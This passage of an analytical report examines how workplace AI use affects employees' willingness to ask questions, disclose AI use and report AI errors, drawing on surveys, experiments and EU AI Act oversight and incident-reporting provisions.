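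The experiment did find one weakness in the groups with AI. Everyone had to produce five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI chose the best of their five about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for the groups with AI. (Choosing at random would give 20%.) Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that human teammates bring friction and dissent, while AI tends to affirm people's ideas. But pairs with AI also had a human teammate and chose no better than individuals with AI. If missing dissent is the reason, having a human teammate isn't enough to fix it. Perhaps people also judge ideas less well when they haven't fully worked them out themselves.

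AI may also have helped the less influential member of each pair. Pairs working without AI tended to write proposals that were either mostly technical or mostly commercial, which suggests that one person's view had often prevailed. More of the proposals written with AI fell in between.

Participants mostly didn't know each other and worked together for a day, so the experiment couldn't capture the familiarity that builds as colleagues ask each other small questions over months. It also didn't count objections. Procter & Gamble helped run the study and has given money to the Harvard institute involved, although the researchers say they worked independently.

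### The case for asking in private

Asking an AI questions in private may well make people more willing to speak up. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that developers prefer AI partly because they don't have to show colleagues the gaps in their knowledge. If asking is less embarrassing, people may ask more and learn more. They may also find it easier to satisfy the unspoken rule that nobody should raise a problem without solid data.

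In the earlier invented example, an analyst was 70% sure that a forecast was too high, but had to be 86% sure to contradict a manager who had praised it in front of the team. If an AI helped the analyst check the sales records and become 90% sure, speaking up would be worthwhile even in that meeting. However, the AI could also wrongly reassure the analyst that the forecast was fine. A colleague might make the same mistake, but would at least know that the analyst had doubts.

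The best evidence for this view comes from *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), which analysed interviews with 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues basic questions about how to do something. They still asked about design, the project's conventions and the client's business rules. One developer used to ask how to implement something and now asks whether the finished version follows the company's rule. The new question is better for catching errors because it prompts the senior colleague to look for them. Another developer reported arriving with "a much more elaborate question".

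Most of the 13 said that they used AI only where they could check the result. One developer, however, let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed an error in it, and the team had to undo the work. Asking a senior colleague might have prevented this, but the developer could get working code without asking.

Evidence that people ask fewer but harder questions can also be misleading. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research on public forums, which recorded what people did instead of relying on their memory. After the release of ChatGPT, people asked fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and on another platform activity fell while questions became more complex. But average difficulty rises whenever the easy questions disappear. If a junior used to ask eight easy questions and two hard ones, and now asks only the two hard ones,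 their questions seem better even though they haven't raised anything new. Evidence for private asking would have to show that the number of hard questions rose, as well as their share.

People can also ask an AI in front of their colleagues. One developer in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026) described a group discussion in which someone says, "wait a minute, guys", opens a chatbot and shares its answer with everyone. The group still hears the question, and somebody may realise that the AI lacks an important fact. Another developer in the study had stopped asking colleagues for advice and worked mostly alone with AI.

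### Predictions that would separate the two views

None of these studies measured error reporting directly. They recorded intentions, recollections, the choice of whom to ask, or the quality of product ideas. Both views also predict that colleagues will hear fewer simple questions, so even an accurate count of those would not settle the matter. The views differ on other outcomes:

| What researchers could count | If AI replaces useful conversations | If AI prepares people to speak up |
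|---|---|---|
| Hard questions to colleagues | No more than before | More |
| Objections to a flawed plan | Fewer | More |
| Share of known errors that people report | Lower | Higher |
| Same mistake by several people | More often | No more often |
| Speaking up by people who used to ask nobody | Little change | Clear increase |

The third row needs an independent count of errors, for the same reason as in Edmondson's hospitals.

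An experiment with new employees could test several of these predictions. A company could randomly assign each newcomer a private AI assistant, an assistant whose conversations the team can see, or no assistant. After three months, each newcomer's team would review a plan with hidden flaws, and the researchers would count the objections people raised and the doubts they admitted only in private. The three-month wait matters because better preparation could help from the first week, while any loss of familiarity would take longer to appear.

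The plan should contain two kinds of flaw, because each view could be right about one of them. A careful person could find the first kind alone by checking the figures, and a private AI should help with that. People would find the second kind only if two of them compared what they knew, for example when one mentions a large order and the other remembers that the customer has closed. If private AI use replaces useful conversations, newcomers with a private assistant should miss more flaws of the second kind, even if they find more of the first.

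## Hiding AI use, mistakes and gaps in knowledge

A payroll clerk who miscalculates back pay with a calculator only has to tell the manager that the figures are wrong. If an AI assistant did the calculation and used last year's rate, the clerk also has to reveal that they used AI and that nobody checked the figures. If the company doesn't allow AI for payroll, the clerk has also broken a rule.

The clerk can avoid most of this by saying, "I used last year's rate". The employees still get their money, but colleagues who use the same assistant won't know to check which rate it picks. A director who reads the error reports would see an ordinary slip and no sign of a problem with the AI.

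### How many people hide their AI use

The most widely quoted figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey began in November 2024 and included more than 48,000 people, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had used it in non-transparent ways, such as concealing it or presenting AI-generated content as their own. 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

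These totals include everyone who did not answer "never". For mistakes, 25% answered "rarely" and 31% "sometimes" or more often. The percentages for hiding AI use and for mistakes add up to 113%, so at least 13% of these employees must have done both. The survey had no question about whether people had told anyone about their mistakes, so it can't show how many went unreported. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that even the anonymous answers understate the problem, because people like to present themselves well.

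A more recent survey gives a different impression. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, published by Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, reports that nearly 80% of 1,006 US knowledge workers surveyed in spring 2026 said they were entirely open with managers and peers about using AI. Attitudes may have changed in the roughly 15 months between the surveys, and the United States may differ from the other 46 countries in the earlier survey. The questions also differed, so someone who is normally open but once passed off an AI's paragraph as their own would count towards both percentages.

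It is also easier to tell colleagues "I use AI a lot" than to tell them which table the AI wrote and that nobody checked it. Even an employee who is open about using AI may therefore hide an AI mistake.

### Looking lazy or incompetent

Jessica Reif, a doctoral candidate at Duke University, became interested in the subject after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use AI because of how others might react. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 people in total, that tested whether such worries are justified. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

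In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or a dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and more replaceable. They also said they would be less likely to tell others about the tool. This is the experiment's most direct evidence on concealment, though it measures only intentions.

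The second experiment showed that the worry was justified. Its 1,215 participants rated fictional employees who had received help from an AI, help from a coworker or no help. They judged the employees with AI help to be the laziest and least competent, so the penalty isn't simply for needing help. In a third experiment, people acting as managers chose whom to hire for a task, and their pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer those who used it daily.

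The penalty disappeared in the fourth experiment when the task clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. Reif also points out that participants were judging strangers, and that the effect might be weaker for a colleague long known for hard work.

Other experiments that kept the work identical had similar results. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped write the code. Atlassian showed 961 US knowledge workers the same email from a fictional colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. Participants who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that these participants rated the colleague "10x lazier", but such a ratio can sound more dramatic than it is, because a tenfold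 rise could be from 2% to 20% or from 9% to 90%.

The colleague's explanation made some difference. When the note said that AI had saved time, 43% of participants would recommend the colleague, compared with 51% when it said that AI had helped to support the team and client. Both percentages were well below that of the group that read nothing about AI.

None of these experiments described the AI user as having made a mistake. A mistake would probably make the penalty worse, since a manager who already suspects that AI users are lazy would see an unchecked error as proof. In a workplace where everyone uses AI, the manager may also judge the clerk's admission more harshly after working with an AI. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people rated another person's work more negatively after working with an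 AI than after working with someone they believed was human.

It isn't clear whether the penalty is the same for everyone. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older workers. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that observers are more likely to see AI as a cover for incompetence when they already stereotype the user's group as less competent. But Reif, Larrick and Soll varied the age, gender and occupation of their fictional employees across 384 descriptions, and found the same penalty regardless. If the penalty differs between groups, those who already have most to lose from admitting a mistake would have even more reason to hide the AI's part in it.

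### Accepting more errors to look less dependent

The experiments described so far recorded ratings and intentions. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) measured what people did when their next job depended on it. Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork to categorize images for $10. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review their results, and the 30% with the best reviews could return at double the pay.

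Some freelancers knew that the reviewer would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the reviewer would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched less often (26.2% of cases versus 30.5%) and was less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%), making nearly three more errors per 100 images. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better.

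The freelancers also knew that the reviewer would judge them only on how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again. They had no good reason to avoid the AI's help, yet they did so to look less dependent on it, and made more mistakes as a result. Telling a third group that the reviewer had heard about their strong record on the platform made no difference.

Almog then rehired some freelancers to rate one another, with pay that depended on their partner's later accuracy. The raters penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. At that rate, a wrong answer copied from the AI would lower a worker's rating about a third more than an ordinary wrong answer. This is only a rough guide to what happens when somebody admits a mistake, because the raters saw totals and heard no admissions.

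A further test suggests the freelancers feared that using AI would make them seem to lack confidence in their own judgement. They could choose whether the company's public feedback would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more than average. An employee who admits to an unchecked AI mistake confirms the suspicion that they let the AI do their thinking.

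Mock jurors, by contrast, judged radiologists more harshly for missing a brain bleed if an AI had found it. Workers can look weak if they follow an AI too readily, and reckless if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong. In both cases, the worker is better off if nobody knows what the AI recommended.

The freelancers in Almog's experiment couldn't hide their AI use, so they reduced it. An office worker with a chatbot on a private phone can keep all the benefits of AI without mentioning it. The experiment therefore shows that people will give up some of the benefits of AI to protect their image, but it doesn't measure concealment.

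### Owning up or getting caught

Disclosing AI use can damage people's trust in someone as well as that person's reputation. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The result held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). The researchers attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people see using AI as a proper way to do the work. Rewording the disclosure didn't prevent the loss, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

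However, Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Whether it pays to hide it therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. Let D be the cost of disclosing AI use, E the larger cost of exposure and q the chance of exposure. Hiding costs q × E on average, so disclosure is the better choice when

q × E > D, or equivalently q > D / E.

With invented values of 2 for D and 5 for E, people would do better to disclose if the chance of exposure were above 40%. The kind of mistake affects that chance:

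| Mistake | Chance that someone traces it to AI | Average cost of hiding the AI | Cost of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's pay rate | 10% | 0.5 | 2 |
| A reference to a report that doesn't exist | 60% | 3 | 2 |

An employee whose work contains an invented reference might as well admit that an AI produced it, because it looks like an AI's mistake. But a clerk can take the blame for an AI's wrong pay rate without mentioning the AI, since the error looks like a human slip. If people reason this way, organisations will mostly hear about AI mistakes that are strange enough to be recognised as an AI's, and less about the plausible ones, which are harder for the next person to spot.

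The penalty for using AI may fade, though the researchers say in University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that this isn't clear. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that people can infer less about someone from their AI use once it is standard practice. The clerk would then find it easier to admit using the assistant, but would still have to admit not checking its figures. That could become more embarrassing as people come to regard checking as the human's main contribution.

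### Fear of punishment

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 56% of employees who used AI at work had done so without knowing whether it was allowed. If they make a mistake this way, they have to find out about the rules when they already have a mistake to report.

Bans do not seem to solve the problem. Employees were most likely to report breaking rules or uploading sensitive material to public AI tools where their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), followed by those whose organisation had a policy on it (56%) and those without one (33%). This is partly true by definition, since anyone who uses generative AI despite a ban is breaking the rules, and nobody can break a policy that doesn't exist. The survey also can't show whether bans cause more of this behaviour or whether organisations introduce them because staff are already careless. Either way, employees at a company with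 a ban would often have to admit to breaking the rules in order to report a mistake made with AI.

People may also fear punishment for reporting a problem with an AI that their employer wants them to use. The AI company WRITER commissioned a survey of 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of the employees surveyed had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten feared retaliation if they told their employer about harmful or unethical behaviour by an AI, but 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

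WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists five countries for this survey (the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Australia), although HRreview describes it as a UK survey. The employees all used AI at work and had non-technical jobs. WRITER sells AI systems to large companies, and its report promotes better governance as the remedy.

The 28% of employees who saw harmful output and the 30% who feared reporting it may not be the same people. If the two were unrelated, about 8% of employees (0.28 × 0.30) would have both seen harmful output and feared reporting it. The overlap could be larger, since seeing a serious problem may make people think about retaliation. The gap between employees and executives is also narrower than it appears, because up to 70% of employees may have felt safe, and an executive who thinks staff are generally comfortable could be right about most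 of them.

These figures also don't show that people are more afraid to report AI problems than other problems. In a survey for the law firm Outten & Golden, described by Fair Play Talks, a third of US employees said that fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting unethical or illegal conduct of any kind. The questions and samples differ, but the two proportions are close, so the fear of reporting AI problems may just be the fear of reporting anything. Both surveys measured feelings and expectations rather than the number of reports people made.

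One pressure specific to AI is the threat to employees who don't use it. According to WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 60% of executives plan to lay off employees who can't or won't adopt AI, and 77% say that those who refuse to become proficient won't be considered for promotion. An employee at such a company may worry that reporting a serious AI mistake will look like resistance to AI. Because colleagues may also think less of people who use AI, the safest course is to use it and say little about its help or its errors.

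### Making oneself replaceable

Participants in Reif's first experiment expected to look more replaceable if they used AI. People who fear being replaced have a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves, including what they know about the AI's errors.

"Knowledge hiding" means deliberately withholding something that a colleague has asked for. It is more active than silence because the employee is avoiding a question. *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* links the fear that AI will take one's job to two forms of knowledge hiding: evasive hiding, in which people give an incomplete answer or promise one that never comes, and pretending not to know. The proposed explanation is that worry about replacement uses up people's physical, emotional and mental energy, leaving them less able to engage with colleagues.

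Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *From Synergy to Strain*, surveyed 348 employees who already worked with AI at knowledge-intensive companies in China. The survey, held in three rounds, linked working with AI to job insecurity, and job insecurity to knowledge hiding. Spacing out the questions makes it less likely that a passing mood affected all the answers, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a company in trouble might push AI on its staff and also make them fear for their jobs. To show that AI was the cause, researchers would have to introduce it in some randomly chosen teams and not in others.

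These studies are about knowledge in general, but the same motive could apply to errors. Imagine an accountant who has learned that the company's AI counts one supplier's credit notes twice. She corrects the total every month and tells nobody. If she reported the fault, somebody would fix it, and the company would have one less reason to employ her. She isn't keeping quiet out of shame, so a promise not to punish mistakes wouldn't persuade her to report it. When she is away, nobody else will know to correct the total, and the error will reach the accounts.

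AI may also make people feel less safe in general. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim, Kim and Lee that links AI adoption to employee depression. The proposed explanation is that staff feel less psychologically safe when their company adopts AI, and become more depressed as a result. As with knowledge hiding, this is an association, so we can't tell whether AI itself or the way managers introduced it made people feel less safe.

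### Pretending to know

An employee who hides a gap in their knowledge is more likely to make a mistake. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (November 2026) described a survey by the AI company Use.ai of 10,417 working adults in the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, the European Union and Latin America. Of those surveyed, 56% said AI made it feel "riskier" to admit not knowing something at work, 49% said managers and colleagues expected them to have asked an AI before asking a person, and 37% said they had pretended to know something at work in the previous six months.

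People pretended to know things long before they had AI, so the last figure needs a pre-AI comparison, which the survey can't provide. The 56% also relies on respondents' memory of how a feeling has changed. Use.ai has an interest in promoting the idea that everybody now consults an AI first.

The difference between age groups is more informative, since everyone answered the same question. Admitting uncertainty felt riskier to 71% of workers aged 18 to 29 and to 44% of those aged 45 and over. The suggested explanation is that younger workers still have to prove themselves, while older colleagues can admit ignorance without losing credibility. Another possibility is that younger workers use AI more, or work with people who do. Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, says that inexperienced employees are also less able to see where an AI is misleading them. If so, the employees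 who most need to admit uncertainty may also be the most reluctant to do so.

In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people rarely said "I don't know" once they had an AI's answer, but many seem to have believed the answer rather than pretended to know. The workers in the Use.ai survey who pretended to know something were aware that they didn't, so feeling safer might help them admit it.

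### What the team was like before

People may talk openly about using an AI assistant in one team but hide their use of the same assistant in another. Reich and colleagues asked 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm whether they used AI tools at work, and 55.7% said yes. They also surveyed the employees about their psychological safety, with statements such as "I won't receive criticism if I admit to an error or mistake".

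Each extra point of psychological safety was associated with 30% higher odds of answering yes (95% interval 13% to 49%). For an average employee, that would raise the chance from about 56% to 62%. A full point is a big difference in this firm, where the standard deviation was only 0.61. A difference of one standard deviation goes with a rise of about 4 percentage points. Experience, seniority and region did not change the link. Among people who used AI, psychological safety did not reliably predict how often they used it or how long ago they had started.

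The researchers conclude that people who feel safe are more willing to try AI, since trying an unfamiliar tool means asking basic questions and making mistakes in front of others. The survey was conducted only once, so it's also possible that using AI makes people feel safer, or that a good manager encourages both.

The difference could also arise because employees who feel safer are more willing to admit they use AI, which resembles the problem with Edmondson's hospital units. The survey counted people who said they used AI, and that number depends on both how many use it and how many admit it. Suppose 65% of employees use AI, both among those who feel less safe and among those who feel safer. If 86% of the users in the first group and 95% of those in the second admit it, 56% of the first group and 62% of the second will say they use AI. That would produce the same difference without anyone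 having tried AI because they felt safe.

This is plausible. Almog cites work by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. But reported frequency of use hardly varied with safety, which counts against this explanation, because someone reluctant to admit using AI would probably also understate how often they use it. The firm could test the two explanations by comparing survey answers with its software records, although the records wouldn't show who uses a public chatbot on a private phone.

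In Atlassian's experiment, participants described how their own team regards AI, from "prohibited" to "celebrated". In companies that celebrated it, the tendency to see a colleague who disclosed AI use as lazier almost vanished, and people rated that colleague as more efficient than one who didn't disclose it. Atlassian concludes that culture is "the real fix". But it randomly assigned only the note disclosing AI use, not the culture, and companies that celebrate AI are concentrated in technology, where people may judge AI users kindly anyway.

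A team can also be enthusiastic about AI without making it safe to report AI mistakes. Its members may welcome a clerk's use of an assistant to calculate back pay, but respond much less warmly if the clerk reports that it got 40 people's wages wrong.

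## What this means for human oversight of AI output

Human oversight means people's ability to notice, question, correct or stop what an AI system produces or does. Training and better software mostly help people notice problems, which is only part of oversight. A company can have someone check every payslip that an AI assistant drafts and still pay people the wrong wages if the person who spots a mistake keeps quiet or nobody acts on the warning.

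### Three places to lose a correction

Suppose an AI produces 100 faulty outputs, and the people who check them have to ask somebody else to make the corrections. The share that gets corrected is

P(noticed) × P(raised if noticed) × P(acted on if raised).

This is a shorter version of the five steps that the lidocaine case illustrated. Feeling responsible for a problem is now part of raising it, and listening is part of acting on it.

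These probabilities are illustrative and don't come from any study. People notice 60% of the faults and at first raise 70% of those they notice. The organisation acts on 80% of the faults they raise. Later, people become more reluctant and raise only 40% of the faults they notice.

| What happens to 100 faulty outputs | People raise 70% | People raise 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 40 | 40 |
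| Somebody notices but says nothing | 18 | 36 |
| Somebody raises the fault but nobody acts | 8 | 5 |
| The organisation corrects the fault | 34 | 19 |

If the company then trained its reviewers until they noticed every fault, it would correct 32 of the 100 (1 × 0.4 × 0.8), still fewer than the original 34. Even 32 is optimistic, because the extra faults that trained reviewers notice are probably the subtle ones, which people feel less sure about and are less likely to mention.

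Managers might not realise anything had gone wrong, because the drop in the number of faults people raise, from 42 to 24, could look as if the AI had improved.

The benefits of AI can outweigh a drop in speaking up. If software helped people notice 90% of the faults but they raised only half of those they noticed, the company would correct 36, slightly more than before. At the lower level of speaking up, though, increasing the share of noticed faults that people raise by ten percentage points would bring the total corrected from 19 to 24, while the same improvement in noticing faults or acting on reports would bring it to about 22.

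The formula leaves out how these steps affect one another. People speak up mainly when they think it will do some good, so a company that ignores warnings will probably hear fewer of them. If it starts acting on only 50% of warnings instead of 80%, corrections fall from 34 to 21. If people notice and start raising only half of what they see, corrections fall further, to 15.

### Can a second review make up for a weaker first one?

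Wiles and colleagues found that managers in firms that list AI agents on their org charts checked AI output less well when the AI was called an employee, but asked for a second review more often. The experiment ended with the request, so it doesn't show what a second reviewer would have caught. A rough calculation can show what would have to be true for the two effects to cancel out.

Let c₁ be the share of errors that the first reviewer catches, e the chance of escalation and c₂ the share of the remaining errors that a second reviewer catches. The total share caught is

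c₁ + (1 − c₁) × e × c₂.

The table uses the experiment's F1 scores as a stand-in for the catch rate. Its escalation rates are the experiment's figures for when managers had something to gain or lose.

| | First reviewer catches | Chance of escalation | Second reviewer catches | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 44% | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| AI employee, label affects only the first reviewer | 37% | 72% | 44% | 57% |
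| AI employee, label affects both reviewers | 37% | 72% | 37% | 54% |

The extra escalation roughly makes up for the weaker checking if the second reviewer works as carefully as someone checking a tool's output. The last row seems more realistic, because the second reviewer would normally work at the same firm and see the same label. Even in the better case, the firm gains almost nothing from paying for 172 reviews per 100 sets of documents instead of 150.

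Recall is a better stand-in than F1 because F1 also penalises false alarms. Using recall in the formula (about 37% for the tool and 30% for the AI employee) gives a total of 49% for the tool. The total for the AI employee is also 49% if the second reviewer is unaffected, and 45% if both reviewers are affected. The conclusion is much the same, but the small advantage in the middle row disappears.

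The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, so that the second reviewer catches the same share of the errors the first missed as they would of all errors. This is optimistic, because errors that one careful person misses are likely to be harder for the next person too. With the F1 figures, the extra escalation is worthwhile only if the second reviewer catches at least 40% of what the first missed. If that share were 20%, the total caught would be 50% for the tool and 46% for the AI employee.

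The formula's assumption that escalation is unrelated to the quality of the first review may also be too pessimistic. The managers who saw the AI-employee label were better at asking for help when they needed it, so their second reviewers would have had more errors to find.

A bigger doubt is whether people would escalate so often at work. The managers in the experiment could earn reward tickets by asking, and no colleague would find out that they had asked. With an unaffected second reviewer, escalation has to stay at about 70% to match the tool's 56%, so a little embarrassment about asking could remove the benefit. The subgroup was also small, and differences of one or two points in these totals aren't meaningful. Extra escalation might offset weaker checking, but a firm shouldn't count on it.

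### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, reserves its detailed oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The analyst's sales forecast and the clerk's payroll assistant probably fall outside both groups, so these duties don't cover much of the AI people use in offices.

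The Act separates providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, which use it in their work. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it.

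The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers before using such a system at work.

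Most of these duties help people notice a problem or act on it, but they do much less to help people raise it with others. Knowing about automation bias won't help an accountant who is sure the AI is wrong but expects the boss to side with it. "Authority" and "support" come closest to addressing this, because an overseer who can reverse a decision alone doesn't have to persuade anybody. But using this authority is personally risky if people blame overseers more for overruling an AI and being wrong, as the mock jurors did with radiologists.

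One rule in Article 14 avoids the problem by requiring a second check, so nobody has to ask for one and admit to being unsure. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently caught 44% of the wrong matches, two people would together stop 69% of them, compared with 56% if the second check happened only half the time.

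*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gives companies more time to prepare by postponing Articles 14 and 26 of the original law. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

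The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

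### Reporting serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* page says that providers of high-risk AI systems must formally report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Broadly, a serious incident is a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

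Providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a likely causal link to the AI, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

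The text of the postponement doesn't mention the reporting duty in Article 73, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged. The duty therefore still formally starts on 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it's unclear how much effect the duty can have before December 2027.

It may also be hard to decide what to report. According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a key problem is that the threshold for a serious incident is hard to apply uniformly. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which asks for comments on a draft, is dated 26 September of that year. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the draft's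 examples as a sign that the Commission wants the reporting duty to apply broadly.

However broadly the Commission interprets the reporting duty, it begins only when an organisation knows that something has happened. If an employee notices that an AI has wrongly rejected a group of job applicants and tells nobody, the employer can't inform the provider, and the provider can't inform the authorities. The law adds these two reporting steps after the employee speaks up, but its 15-day limit does nothing to encourage the employee to do so.

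Most near misses fall outside this system because a serious incident requires actual harm. If the employee notices the rejections in time and reverses them, there may be nothing to report under Article 73. The duty in Article 26 to report a risk could still apply, but only if the employer hears about the near miss.

Two details of Article 73 would be useful inside any organisation. Providers may send an incomplete report first and the full one later, whereas employees often believe they need solid data before they say anything. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A clerk who corrects an AI-drafted payslip and saves over the original destroys the evidence of what went wrong.

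### AI errors in hospitals

When a high-risk AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the AI Act limits the duty to report incidents to breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to a patient comes under the separate rules for medical devices. A hospital therefore can't rely on incident reports under the AI Act to find out how often its AI fails.

It is hard to say how often hospital staff fail to report an AI's errors, but there is better evidence on medical harm in general. At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University cited a study in which one in four hospital inpatients had suffered harm. He said that efforts to reduce many risks depend on spontaneous reports, and so prevent less harm than they should.

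Staff are unlikely to report AI errors much more reliably than other errors, and there are reasons to expect them to report AI errors less reliably. If an AI and a radiologist both miss a brain bleed, the case looks like any other missed bleed, and the person who reports it may not mention the AI or even know it was used. Bates also described worries about who will be liable when a language model invents medical information. A doctor who isn't sure who will be blamed has a reason to leave the AI out of the report.

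But this argument rests on general research, so it can't be used to estimate what share of an AI's errors staff report. To measure that, a hospital would need an independent count of the errors, as in Edmondson's study. Reviewers could compare the AI's stored outputs with patients' final diagnoses, then check which of the errors appear in incident reports. If they found 50 consequential errors and staff had reported 5 of them, the reporting rate would be 10%. The logs that Article 26 requires could help, although the requirement doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

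Bates hopes that automated detection will find harm that nobody reports. That would reduce the need for anyone to speak up, but people behave differently when a machine records their mistakes. At the same workshop, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical students who were so afraid of an AI training system recording their errors that they performed unnaturally. A hospital that uses automated detection to discipline staff could record errors more completely but cause staff to perform worse.

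### Silence among the people who build AI

Overseers can only understand an AI's limits if its provider describes them honestly, which depends on whether the provider's staff speak up. If an engineer knows that a hiring system performs badly on unusual CVs but doesn't mention it, the customer's overseers won't know to look for that problem.

Such silence seems to be very common. In an October 2026 survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned the fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% the fear of losing shares in the company, including shares they would receive only if they stayed.

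But the headline overstates the result. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count towards the 82%. The figure also includes anyone who had ever kept quiet, and the two percentages imply that 28% had done so exactly once. Keeping quiet at least once in a career may not be unusual in any industry, and the survey did not compare its respondents with other workers.

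Without a clear account of whom Movchan Agency surveyed and how it found them, the 82% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for AI workers as a whole. The reasons people gave are more useful, because they point to a financial risk that most office workers don't face. An analyst who wrongly challenges a forecast may look foolish, but an engineer who speaks up at a fast-growing AI company could lose shares worth more than several years' salary.

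An anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, may provide better evidence. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey, and respondents don't have to name their employer. Anonymity should make people more candid, but it also makes it harder to check who they are, and AIWI has a position on the issue too.

Rank may matter as well as money. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists whose close work with users put them in a good position to notice problems. But they had little power in their wider team, so they were poorly placed to get those problems fixed and had to compromise on analytical practices they considered important.

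### A named human owner

Wiles and colleagues suggest that organisations pair each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and set review standards so that people don't escalate instead of checking. They didn't test either idea. The case for a named owner comes from other research, which found that people are more likely to raise problems they feel are theirs.

An owner also gives everyone else someone to report errors to. A clerk who finds that the payroll assistant uses last year's rate may not know whether to contact the manager, the IT department or the software company. If the owner's name is on the screen and staff can see that the owner fixes errors, the clerk has more reason to believe that a report will make a difference.

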